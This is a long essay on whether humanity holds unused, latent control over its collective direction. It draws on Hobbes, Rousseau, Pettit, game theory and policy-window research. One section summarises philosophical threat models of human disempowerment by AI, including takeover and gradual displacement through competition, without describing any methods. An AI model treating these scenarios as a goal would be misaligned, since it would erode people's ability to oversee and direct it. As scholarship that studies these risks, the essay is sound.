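# Humanity's unused power to steer its course, and what crises show about it

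## Control that is used and control held in reserve

Whether humanity can collectively choose how its civilization develops is a question for political philosophy and history, and the rise of artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a practical one as well. Households control their budgets and parliaments control their laws, but it is much less clear that anyone controls the overall path from farming through industry to whatever comes next. Some researchers fear that humanity could lose control of that path to AI systems. This fear makes sense only if humanity has some control to lose, and writers disagree about whether it does.

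Lee (2021) puts the sceptical case bluntly in *Are We Losing Control?*: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Lee, an engineer, thinks that technology develops by something like natural selection. Engineers supply the variations, while existing tools, earlier software and users' habits largely determine which ones survive. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about the fishing boats of Brittany. Every boat is copied from another, and a badly made one sinks before anybody copies it, so in a sense the sea fashions the boats. Lee also questions who "we" are, and finds the idea of 7.8 billion people controlling anything together absurd. Yet he does not recommend giving up. Laws and education can nudge the process, he writes, and gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. This concedes that people have some control over technology, but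 leaves open how much they have and who has it.

Others reply that humanity can coordinate but seldom does, and that this capacity shows when the stakes become clear, as in wartime mobilization or the repair of the ozone layer. They can accept nearly everything Lee says about ordinary times, but they reject the inference that people cannot steer because they seldom do.

*The Choice Transition*, an essay on the forces that shape history, argues that humanity cannot yet coordinate well enough to choose its path. But it has some foresight, some preferences about the distant future and some ability to act together, so the obstacles are matters of degree. People deliberately eradicated smallpox and put astronauts on the Moon. But people in the 1870s probably did not hope to leave their great-great-grandchildren a world with nuclear weapons, social media and climate change. The essay adds that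 support and competence alone do not explain well which attempts to shape the world succeeded.

### Exercised and latent control

This dispute involves two meanings of "control." Exercised control means that people choose a direction and their choice changes what happens. Latent control is the capacity to steer if people came to want to, whether or not they ever use it. Latent control is an old idea, and Thomas Hobbes pictured a version of it in which a people holds final authority while others govern.

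A block of thirty flats shows the difference between using control and holding it in reserve. A managing agent sets the heating, hires the cleaners and picks the contractors. A majority of the owners can dismiss the agent, with one vote for each flat, but the building runs tolerably and for ten years nobody calls a meeting. The owners could control the agent in that time, but they don't. Then an investor buys sixteen of the flats. The agent goes on running the building in the same way at the same price, but the other fourteen owners can no longer dismiss the agent by themselves, however badly the building is run later. This is a real loss, even though they had not used the power in those ten years.

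Latent control also comes in degrees, depending on how many people have to want a change, how strongly they have to want it, and how long they have to wait. If the rules require six months' notice of a meeting and the boiler fails in January, the right to dismiss the agent can't be used in time to restore the heat that winter. Similarly, a majority of citizens who want the government to close a particular factory tomorrow will usually fail because courts and legislatures stand in the way, but they may well succeed within a few years. Anyone who claims that a group "could" steer should therefore specify how long it would take and how broad and strong the support would have to be.

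Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a definition that helps here. Control, for them, is the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it comes whatever people do. Nor does a lottery winner control the draw, because luck is not reliable. A person or group in control needs, on their account, four things:

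- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- parts whose own goals are sufficiently in line with the whole.

This definition describes an ability, so it seems to cover control that nobody is using. Yet Chin and colleagues also call being in control an active state, which requires someone to be doing something. Before the sale, the thirty owners met the definition but not this further requirement.

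Some of the disagreement between Lee and his critics arises because one side is talking about exercising control and the other about the ability to exercise it. But they also disagree about facts, which are hard to establish because an ability that people never use leaves very little evidence. From the pavement, a block whose owners could dismiss the agent looks the same as one whose owners could not. To find out whether people have such an ability, one has to look at occasions when somebody tried to use it, and for whole societies those occasions are mostly crises.

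### Why wanting the same thing is not enough

A group's capacity has a weakness that an individual's does not, because the members may all want the same result and have the means to achieve it, yet still fail to do so. Economists and political scientists call it a collective action problem when all would gain if all contributed, but each gains by leaving the work to others.

Suppose two towns share a polluted lake. If a town treats its sewage, it costs that town 3 units, and the cleaner water is worth 2 units to each town. The table shows the net result for both.

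| | Town B treats its sewage | Town B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Town A treats its sewage** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −1, B: 2 |
| **Town A does not** | A: 2, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B treats its sewage, A gets 1 by doing the same and 2 by doing nothing. If B does nothing, A loses 1 by treating its sewage and gets 0 by doing nothing. Whatever B does, A does better by doing nothing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 0, although both would prefer to treat their sewage and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Chin and colleagues see it in arms races, where each side arms because the other might.

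The difficulty remains even when there is more to gain. Suppose a contribution costs the contributor *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* parties. A collective action problem exists whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, because the contribution then benefits the group as a whole but leaves the contributor worse off. With a hundred towns around the lake and the same figures, universal treatment leaves each town with 197 units. A single town that shirks gets 198, but if every town shirks, they all get nothing.

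If the two towns can set up an authority that fines a town 1.5 units for not treating its sewage, then doing nothing yields 0.5 when the other town treats its sewage and −1.5 when it does not. Treating the sewage is now the better choice in both cases. Towns that can create such an authority have latent control over the lake even before they create it. Two towns with no court above them and no trust between them may lack that control even if they have the money, the engineers and the wish for clean water. A group has latent control only if it has some means of acting together, or the time to build one.

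In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi applies this reasoning to civilization as a whole. The bad case, which Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", is one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers drew more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the people they displaced, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused the change if they had been given a choice. But nobody in the Stone Age could have organized a refusal across continents. People had neither exercised nor latent control over the outcome, so Lee's verdict fits the case well.

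Assadi names three conditions that could keep competition from deciding the future. A world government could forbid practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Several powers could coordinate strongly enough to forbid them by agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. If competition wins whenever all three are absent, the chance of an unchosen future is at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), where *p* is the probability of a world government, *q* the probability of strong coordination if there is no world government, and *r* the probability of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. If each probability is one half, the chance is at least one in eight. That figure is only an illustration, but it is hard to dismiss the possibility without great confidence in at least one of the three conditions.

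Competition evidently leaves societies more room for choice today than it did in the Stone Age. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently at some cost to their economies, and that constitutions and religions can last for centuries without giving anyone an obvious competitive edge. Assadi suspects that this room for choice may not last, since it depends partly on incomes far above subsistence and on technology that changes too fast for competition to eliminate less efficient ways of living.

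People may need to see a danger clearly before they respond to it collectively, but seeing it does not guarantee that they will. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast, that people can all see a disaster coming and still find it very hard to coordinate against it. He gave the example of the world wars, where efforts to prevent the war can contribute to it.

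### States, coalitions and the species

Much also depends on who holds the control. A state has a government that can make decisions, and laws, taxes and police to enforce them. A coalition of states can agree on a goal but usually relies on its members to carry it out. The human species has no government and no membership that could sign an agreement. As Chin and colleagues describe it, humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and its apparent goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people and countless institutions.

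A statement can be true at one of these levels and false at another. When two rival governments are building missiles, each controls its own arsenal, because it decides how many to build and could order fewer next year. But neither chose the combined size of the two arsenals, which may be far larger than either wanted. If the two sign a treaty and keep to it, they gain control of that total as a coalition, which neither could do alone. The rest of humanity, which would share the consequences of a war, has had no say at any stage.

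Confusion between the levels also makes the optimists' case look stronger. Chin and colleagues cite the response to ozone loss as a control loop that worked at the scale of humanity: people sensed that the ozone layer was thinning, decided to ban the chemicals responsible, and carried out the ban. The ban benefited the species, but governments decided on it, so it is at least as natural to credit a coalition of states. Chin and colleagues also cite the Kyoto Protocol and the United Nations development goals as cases of goal-setting on humanity's behalf, but by their own definition setting a goal is only half of control.

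Lee is right that 7.8 billion people do not act as one agent, but it does not follow that nobody can change where they are heading, because a coalition or one powerful state might. *The Choice Transition* allows for either, and also for a world in which many people with different preferences foresee problems well enough to cooperate in avoiding them.

A state, too, can steer its course while most of its people have no say in it. Duvenaud mentions North Korea, whose people would have changed their form of government long ago if they had had almost any say in it. Saying that "the country" controls its course leaves out what most of them would care about, which is that their rulers control it and they don't.

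### Three ways to lose power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms that a loss of power to AI could take.

Someone has power over you if they can get you to do things you would not otherwise do, and they dominate you if that power is illegitimate. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they have agreed to it and it serves them. Incapacitation means losing the capacity to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friendships and meaningful things to do. Disenfranchisement concerns the species as a whole, and means that humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Rule by a single human dictator would not count as disenfranchisement, however bad it was for everybody else, because a human would still be deciding.

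These losses can occur separately. The dictator's subjects are dominated while humanity keeps its influence. Bales also imagines the opposite case, where people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well there while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. Nobody in that future has to be incapacitated, but humans have no say in the broadest course of events.

Following the political philosopher Philip Pettit, Bales treats power over others as an ability that exists whether or not its holder uses it. AI systems that could compel humans, and answered to no one, would plausibly dominate them even without giving an order. Bales sets this case aside because it follows fairly easily from his assumptions about how capable the systems would be, and concentrates on power in active use. But if an AI system's unused power over people is real, then people's unused power over their own institutions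 should be real too, and they can lose it without noticing. The parallel is imperfect, since a single system can use its power at will, whereas a population has to solve a collective action problem first.

In 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four co-authors described how such a loss might come about through what they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that humans could lose their influence over society without any sudden takeover, even if every AI system did what its operators wanted. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, thinkers and citizens. As AI replaces people in those roles, the pressure to serve human interests weakens. Competition drives the replacement, since a firm or government that keeps people in important positions falls behind one that does not. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, but the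 result can be a civilization that pursues growth for its own sake and that almost nobody would have chosen.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that human control over states is already very weak in many ways, and that Western states have treated people well because they needed them. He therefore partly agrees with Lee about the present. He worries that people will lose a power they now hold but rarely have to use, like the vote the fourteen owners had. He also sees grounds for hope, since AI advisers loyal to their users could help people foresee trouble and coordinate against it. He considers it an open question which of the two effects would be stronger.

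### Four questions for the historical cases

History can settle part of this dispute, provided that one puts the same questions to each case.

1. What share of humanity acted? A government that reorganizes its whole economy demonstrates what a state can do. It is weak evidence about coalitions, and weaker still about the species.

2. Did people choose the result, or did rivalry force it on them? A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied still counts as a choice, as Assadi points out, if it lies within the range that the main parties would have bargained over. The spread of farming does not. Many cases will be mixed, because a country that converts its factories to war production shows great power to redirect its resources and may have had little freedom to do otherwise.

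3. Did the action change the course that events would otherwise have taken? This is the test of the foregone conclusion in Chin and colleagues. A treaty that bans what firms were about to abandon anyway is poor evidence of steering.

4. Whose cooperation did it need? Some responses require a few dozen officials and company directors, others the labour, taxes or compliance of millions. Automation could leave the former intact while it removes the need for the latter.

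The Moon landing is a mixed example of humanity steering its course. The United States did it in open rivalry with the Soviet Union. But it is hard to believe that anyone would have walked on the Moon in 1969 without a deliberate decision to go there, and that decision needed taxpayers to fund it and a large workforce to build the rockets.

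## Two models of unused power: the sleeping sovereign and virtual control

The owners of the thirty flats could control their agent only because they could call a meeting and vote. In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes examines the same requirement for whole peoples. He supposes that a people meets, chooses a monarch for life and goes home, and asks who then holds supreme authority. His answer depends on what the people decided about its next meeting before it left. He distinguishes four cases and compares each to a king who goes to sleep.

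| What the people arranged | Who holds final authority | The sleeping king |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The monarch, who may also name a successor | A king with no heir dies in his sleep, and his deputy keeps the kingdom |
| A time and place to meet after the monarch's death | The people, while the monarch has only the use of its authority | The king wakes and takes his kingdom back |
| Times and places to meet during the monarch's life | The people, who can dismiss the ruler early | The king is awake and can cancel the deputy's commission when he likes |
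| Meetings only at the monarch's command | The monarch, absolutely | The king cannot wake unless his deputy agrees, so he loses his power and his life |

A people that has arranged its next meeting keeps its power in the meantime, even though it does not use it. Hobbes compares this to a king's sleep, when "the Acts of commanding ceases, the Power remaines". His example of a ruler whom the people can dismiss early is the Roman dictator. During the war with Hannibal, the Romans made Fabius Maximus dictator and later raised his second-in-command, Minucius, to equal power. They could not have promoted Minucius if they had permanently given their authority to Fabius.

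The monarch who alone can summon the people may have promised to do so, but Hobbes thinks this promise binds nobody, because the body that received it no longer exists. For him, a people exists only as an organised body. Without a publicly known day and place, its members will meet in factions or not at all, and nobody can attribute an act or a right to such a crowd. Even a fixed date may not be enough, because a danger could overwhelm the city before the next meeting. Either the intervals must be short enough to prevent this, or somebody must hold delegated authority to deal with the danger.

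### From Bodin to the modern referendum

In *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016), the historian Richard Tuck places Hobbes's passage in the history of the distinction between sovereignty, the authority to settle the basic structure of a state, and government, the work of running it. The French jurist Jean Bodin drew this distinction in 1566. Because people associated it with democracy, the leading European theorists ignored or rejected it for about a century before Jean-Jacques Rousseau took it up again.

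Rousseau used the distinction between sovereignty and government to answer a practical objection. The citizens of ancient republics could spend much of their time in the assembly, but the Genevans, as he told them in 1764, were merchants and artisans who had to earn a living. They could not govern, but they could still be sovereign if they voted on the fundamental laws and left everything else, even decisions to go to war, to a smaller body. Rousseau also wanted citizens to vote without first conferring with one another. Tuck considers this almost as important as the distinction itself, because people who only have to vote don't need to gather in one place. Tuck finds the same arrangement in most modern states, where a popular vote ratifies the constitution and elected assemblies make the ordinary laws.

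Rousseau saw that a people that seldom acts may stop paying attention. He argued that busy citizens cannot watch their government all the time, so they need one whose intrigues are easy to see. In *The Social Contract* he also called for assemblies on fixed dates that no ruler could cancel. Each would open with votes on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to keep the people running it.

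The Americans were among the first to try such a vote. In 1778 the people of Massachusetts voted 9,972 to 2,063 against a constitution drafted by their legislature, as the law professor Aziz Huq recounts in *The People Reconsidered* (2016). Delaware's convention adopted its constitution without a popular vote. Opinion in Massachusetts was divided. Tuck counts the pamphleteer William Whiting among the supporters of the distinction, but Lenowitz and Schwartzberg say in *Insomnia and Other Constitutional Pathologies* (2017) that Whiting opposed it in 1778 because he thought a government could exist without the people's explicit authorisation.

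The federal Constitution fits Hobbes's scheme awkwardly. Under Article V, nobody can amend it without the consent of Congress or the states. Huq points out that, on Tuck's analysis, the American people exercised its sovereignty once and then denied itself any further opportunity to do so, which in Hobbes's terms means it dissolved itself.

### Does a sleeping people have a will?

The legal scholar Martin Loughlin, who reviewed Tuck's book in the London Review of Books, asks how a sleeping sovereign can still have a will. If the constitution works without one, representative democracy may be aristocracy in disguise. Loughlin thinks the problem comes from following Hobbes, for whom sovereignty belongs to a particular holder. He prefers Rousseau's view as he reads it, in which sovereignty is a relation between a people and its institutions that is part of everyday political life and can stay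 active even if the people sleeps.

Shortly before Britain's June 2016 referendum on European Union membership, Loughlin denied that the vote would wake the sovereign. The governing party had called it, at a moment of its own choosing, to manage its internal divisions. The people were in a position like that of the king who can wake only with his deputy's consent. But they voted against the government's advice, the prime minister resigned, and Britain left the Union in 2020. A people that meets only by permission can evidently still overrule whoever gave the permission, which Hobbes's scheme does not allow for.

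Before Hobbes wrote, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius raised a more radical doubt by refusing to look for a deeper sovereign behind the working government. As Huq explains, Grotius held that we know powers by what they do, and that powers with the same effects should have the same name. On this principle, the fourteen remaining owners lost nothing when the investor bought the other flats. Lee argues in much the same way that humanity never had control.

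The principle is sound only if "effects" includes what would happen if somebody tried to use the power. A fire door that nobody has opened for ten years differs from a wall painted to look like one, because the door would open if someone pushed it. But Grotius is right that calling a people sovereign adds nothing unless their sovereignty would change what happens in some circumstances. Anyone who claims that such a power exists should say what those circumstances are.

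### Control by someone who stands by

In "The Virtual Reality of Homo Economicus" (1995), Pettit gives the example of a herdsman who lets his animals go their own way while they keep to the right course, and steps in only when they stray. If none stray, he does nothing and the herd still ends up where he wants it. Pettit calls this virtual control.

Pettit first used the idea to solve a puzzle about economics. Economists explain behaviour by self-interest, yet people mostly seem to act from habit, loyalty or a sense of fairness. Hindriks (2021) sets out the solution in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*. People follow custom unless it goes too far against their interests. When it does, "the alarm bells of self-interest" ring, and people begin to calculate their own advantage. Self-interest is like a pair of posts beside the path of a rolling ball, which touch the ball only if it veers.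 Pettit has since applied the idea to democracy.

Pettit (2000) argues in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* that a cause that is doing nothing can explain why a pattern is resilient, even if it does not explain why the pattern arose or has continued. In the example of a ball rolling between posts, the posts did not start the ball and do not keep it moving, but they explain why a gust of wind would not carry it off course. An observer who cannot see the posts therefore cannot tell whether they are there by watching the ball roll straight on a calm day, and has to wait for wind.

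Hindriks objects that Pettit's standby causes are often active all along. In one of Pettit's examples, a golfer starts weighing the costs and benefits of her club only when the fees go up. Hindriks thinks she was probably already comparing costs when she joined. The objection also applies to politics. A government that drops a tax plan for fear of the next election is responding to voters before they have done anything. So voters exercise some of their seemingly latent control every day, because governments anticipate their reactions, and some of the quiet that looks like consent reflects governments' fear of what voters would do. We can't rule out either possibility just by observing that voters are quiet.

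Control also requires more than influence, because on Pettit's account the influence has to push things towards a target that suits the controller. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) illustrates this with a man who stands in the middle of a road and waves his arms. Drivers brake and swerve, so he influences the traffic, but he cannot direct it unless they take his gestures for signals with some authority. Humanity is often in his position, because what eight billion people buy, burn and vote for changes the future enormously without moving it towards anything they have chosen.

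However, a controller need not give orders or get its way every time. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) imagines someone who spends too much on weekend trips and gives a friend their passport, to be returned only at a week's notice. When the traveller asks for it on a Friday, the friend refuses. This frustrates the traveller but follows the traveller's own terms, so the friend does not dominate them. Pettit thinks a state that taxes and restricts its citizens could likewise avoid dominating them, if they had equal shares in an influence that kept it within terms they could all accept. He considers this more realistic than asking every citizen to consent. He also rejects a single popular will that commands the state, because the outvoted minority would still live under the will of others.

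The two models differ in what prompts the controller to act. Hobbes's sleeping people wakes on an appointed day, whether or not anything is wrong, while Pettit's herdsman steps in only when he sees an animal stray. A society that relies on the herdsman's method therefore needs someone to watch for problems. If it relies on an appointed day instead, it can't act on a problem until that day comes, however urgent the problem is.

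### When a crowd has a power

Unlike a herdsman, a crowd can act only if its members coordinate. If a group had every power that its members could exercise by coordinating, groups everywhere would have powers. Critics of Pettit's school of thought give the example of strangers in a restaurant, who could join forces to keep the next customer out. If the mere possibility of coordination gives citizens control of their government, it also gives these diners control over who comes in.

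Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, answer with two conditions. A group has the ability to stop something only if its members' joint action would succeed, and if they would take that action whenever each of them cared enough about the result. The diners fail the second condition, and groups with much better reasons to act may fail it too.

In their model, two people can each join an effort that works only if both do. Anyone who joins loses *c*, and each person gains *v* if the effort works. Let *c* be 1 and *v* be 5.

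| | Second person joins | Second person stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **First person joins** | 4, 4 | −1, 0 |
| **First person stays out** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each of the two towns on the polluted lake did better by shirking, whatever the other did. In this case, each person wants to join if the other does. But if each expects the other to stay out, each does better by staying out too, so neither joins. Raising *v* from 5 to 500 does not help, since a person who joins alone still loses 1 and achieves nothing. Ingham and Lovett conclude that a pair in this situation lacks the ability, even though nothing prevents them from joining and both would be glad if they did. Acting together is usually harder in larger groups, because people do not know what the others want and can hope to benefit without contributing.

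This makes the definition of latent control more demanding. There must be actions that would bring about the result, and it must also be true that people would take them if they wanted the result enough.

A known time and place can, however, change people's expectations. In the autumn of 1989, East Germans had no effective right to assemble against their government, but people in Leipzig knew that others would gather on Monday evenings after the prayers at St Nicholas Church. On 9 October some 70,000 marched through the city, and the security forces let them pass. Hobbes would have called them a multitude, but their Monday gathering served as a substitute for his appointed day, even though no constitution had established it.

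### Whether humanity meets the conditions

Both models require someone to notice when things go wrong. Those who hold the power must be able to assemble, or at least act together, and reach a decision that others obey. How much of this can the human species do?

Humanity notices dangers fairly well. Satellites, laboratories and disease registers detect changes that no earlier generation could have seen. But few people read the measurements, and the model of the two joiners shows that knowing about a danger is the smaller part of what a group needs in order to act. Its members must also have reason to expect that the others will act.

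No vote on the affairs of the species is open to every human being. The United Nations General Assembly meets in regular session every September in New York, but its members are 193 governments. In *When sovereigns stir*, the legal theorist Neil Walker (2018) extends the image of the sleeping sovereign to politics below and above the state. His examples include the European Union, which divides sovereignty among overlapping authorities, and populations that claim sovereignty for themselves. These are new claimants to power over only part of humanity.

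Deciding would be hard even if everyone could attend. The French pamphleteer Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès argued in 1789 that people form a common will by proposing, listening and changing their minds, and Huq thinks Sieyès's scepticism about head counts should be revived. Huq also appeals to Kenneth Arrow, the economist who showed that no simple procedure reliably turns individual preferences into a collective one. Pettit gives a related example, which can be adapted to a threat. One voter thinks the threat is real and the proposed remedy would work, a second thinks the threat is real but the remedy useless, and a third thinks the remedy would work but the threat is imaginary. Two of the three believe the threat is real and two believe the remedy would work, but two also reject the statement that both are true.

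Parliaments have these problems too, but they can still pass laws because people accept the results of their procedures as final. Humanity has no such procedure, so its decisions would be unlikely to be obeyed. Most UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and it depends on governments to carry them out.

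Pettit, who gave virtual control its name, is doubtful about control at this level. He calls the division of the world into states close to irreversible. No state dares to give up its power, for fear that others would take over its people and territory, and there is nobody of whom one could demand that the whole system change. He therefore thinks it makes only "speculative sense" to ask whether the system is justified. He is speaking of the system as a whole, though, and governments have changed parts of it by treaty.

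The sleeping sovereign, then, is wrong as a description of humanity, which has never been awake by Hobbes's test. Virtual control fits a little better, provided that governments do the controlling. The claim that humanity has power in reserve makes most sense as a claim that enough governments would act together, and soon enough, if enough people wanted them to. Whether people outside those governments share in the control is a separate question, as the case of North Korea showed.

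### Capacities that fail when called on

That claim is about what would happen, and philosophers have found such claims hard to analyze even for household objects. A glass packed in foam is still fragile though it doesn't break when dropped, so "fragile" can't simply mean "would break if dropped." Mark Johnston called a disposition masked when something else stops it from showing. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the current the instant anything touches the wire. The wire is live, but anyone who tests it will find it dead. Philosophers call such a disposition finkish.

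Either could happen to the owners of the flats. If the only room large enough for a meeting floods, their power to dismiss the agent is masked until they find another room. If instead the lease lets the agent cancel the vote of any owner who signs a call for a meeting, owners can lose their votes by trying to use them. Companies use a similar device, the "poison pill", to protect themselves from takeovers. Once a hostile buyer holds more than a set fraction of the shares, the other shareholders may buy new ones cheaply, which shrinks the buyer's stake.

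Optimists about humanity's reserve capacity tend to assume that it is masked, meaning that apathy, distraction or short-term politics keeps it from showing and a crisis will remove these obstacles. It could also be finkish, meaning that the event that makes the stakes clear also removes the capacity, by destroying the trust and using up the time that a joint response needs. For example, two rivals might be able to agree to disarm while war seems unlikely, but not dare to once it looks likely. In that case a more vivid warning would not help, and the governments would have to make their agreement before the crisis.

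A pair who stay out because each expects the other to are harder to classify. Ingham and Lovett say the two lack the ability, but one could also say they have it and their expectations mask it. The choice of word matters little. The pair are close to having the power if a phone call would change what they expect, and far from it if they would need ten years to build trust.

The opposite illusion is also possible. David Lewis imagined someone who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. The dish breaks when struck, even though it isn't fragile. Similarly, a group can seem to have a capacity for joint action that it lacks, because something else led it to produce the result that capacity would have produced.

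### What a success is worth as evidence

Rivalry is the commonest impostor of this kind. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much it matters. In its odds form the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose a success in a crisis is offered as evidence that humanity has a real capacity to act together. Let *k* be the chance that this capacity, if it exists, would have produced the success without help from rivalry, and let *r* be the chance that rivalry would have produced the success without the capacity. Assuming the two work independently and nothing else could have produced the success, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *r*) if the capacity exists and *r* if it does not. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio of 1 + *k*(1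 − *r*)/*r*.

Suppose that someone starts with odds of 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%, and that *k* is 0.8.

| | Rivalry alone had a 10% chance of success | Rivalry alone had a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for a success | 8.2 | 1.09 |
| Probability of the capacity after a success | 67% | 21% |
| Probability of the capacity after a failure | 5% | 5% |

A success that rivalry would probably have brought about anyway barely changes the estimate. Ten independent successes like this multiply the odds by about 2.3, much less than a single success that rivalry worked against. The wartime conversion of factories by states in the Second World War belongs mostly on the right of the table.

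In the bottom row, a failure lowers the odds by the same factor in both columns, because under these assumptions it happens only when neither rivalry nor the capacity produces success. Cases dominated by rivalry can therefore count heavily against a capacity for joint action but hardly at all in its favour. The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because rivalry often gets in the way of cooperation. If rivalry reduced *k* from 0.8 to 0.2, a failure would lower the probability only from 20% to about 17%.

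All these numbers are invented, and for real cases people will disagree about *r* most of all.

### The crises that nobody recorded

Even an honest list of cases is a biased sample, because nobody can study a crisis that killed everyone. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this bias the anthropic shadow. If a certain kind of confrontation ended in human extinction half the time, anyone looking back on three of them would still find that humanity had survived all three. They would find the same if the chance were one in a hundred. On this argument, an unbroken record of survival shows neither that the danger was small nor that people handled it well.

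Philosophers disagree about how far the argument goes. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner would not have lived to observe any other outcome, but would be foolish to conclude that there is nothing to explain. Presumably the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, surviving a crisis is evidence for hypotheses that made survival likely, whether they involve human skill or a danger that was milder than it looked. To distinguish between those two explanations, one also needs to know how the crisis was resolved, especially how much depended on an accident or on one person's decision.

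The shadow applies mainly to dangers that could have left nobody to write the history, such as a large enough nuclear war. A failed response to a pandemic or a financial collapse would normally leave many witnesses, so historians can compare failures with successes.

A different bias makes people look less capable than they are. When virtual control works well, the herdsman turns the animals early, so there is no stampede to record. In the years before 2000, programmers corrected software that stored years as two digits and might have misread the new date. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that there had never been much danger.

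## What sets off a collective response, and why slow threats often do not

The programmers who fixed the Y2K bug before 2000 had a deadline that everyone knew, but most dangers have none. A tanker runs aground without warning, and a pollutant can do harm for decades without any date by which people must decide what to do about it.

A collective response to such a danger usually takes four steps. Somebody notices a sign of trouble, enough people pay attention to it at the same time, somebody offers a workable proposal, and those with authority adopt it. In the block of flats, one owner finds damp in the basement, tells the others, gets a builder's estimate and puts it to a vote. If the other owners are busy with a quarrel about parking, or no builder knows how to cure the damp, the wall keeps rotting even though one owner knows about it.

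### How a window opens

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon described a similar process in government. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, he distinguished three streams of activity. The problem stream includes the problems competing for officials' attention. The policy stream includes the proposals that specialists have worked out, often long before anyone wants them. The politics stream includes the balance of parties, the demands of interest groups and the national mood as politicians perceive it. When the three come together, they open a policy window, a short period in which supporters of a proposal can try to get it adopted.

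Officials learn about problems from statistics and reports on existing programmes, but Kingdon thought these often fail to move them. A problem needs a push, which may be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. AIDS had been killing Americans for years before the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020), the Reagan administration began to define the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only after his death.

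Kingdon called such pushes focusing events, but he defined them loosely. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the term a definition researchers could test. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a definable area or group of people, or reveals that such harm could follow. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials have little chance to settle the matter before voters hear about it. Birkland included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

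Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their political effects differed. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Birkland found that the outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible and couldn't be shown on television as oiled seabirds could, and the two sides in the argument over nuclear power already held firm positions.

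School shootings in the United States fit the definition of a focusing event well and attract enormous attention, yet they seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that when an issue is this divisive, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other. By contrast, the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed aviation security worldwide. Attention is therefore most likely to change policy where proposals are ready and opposition is weak or divided. Even then, a new law may do little more than send extra money to the agencies that failed, so DeLeo and colleagues do not count legislation alone as proof that a government has learned. They also report that an opportunity for policy change more often comes from accumulated experience than from a single event.

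### Attention that fades

Windows close partly because people lose interest. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. A dramatic series of events brings the problem to light, and people feel both alarm and confidence that they can solve it.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
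4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened or grow bored, and some other issue reaches the second stage.
5. The problem settles into a long twilight of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs observed that a problem is often at its worst in the first stage of the public attention cycle, before most people have heard of it. He thought the cycle was most likely when the problem hurts a minority, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful group, and the problem does not stay exciting. He also noted that the agencies and programmes created while enthusiasm is high usually outlast it.

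Later polls partly supported his view. Resources for the Future's *environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of American surveys and found that people had mostly stopped naming pollution when asked for the biggest problems, but that support for protecting the environment had lasted. Asking for the biggest problems measures how people rank issues, and an issue can fall in rank because another has become more urgent, even if nobody cares less about it.

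Attention can shift quickly. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* measured the share of all links posted on Facebook in the United States that mentioned climate change or global warming. The median daily share was 0.25% between August 2019 and late March 2020, and 0.05% from then until early August, after COVID-19 had arrived. Because this is a share of all links, part of the fall may come from a surge in posts about other things, but neither the climate nor the evidence about it had changed in those weeks.

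### One person in a hundred

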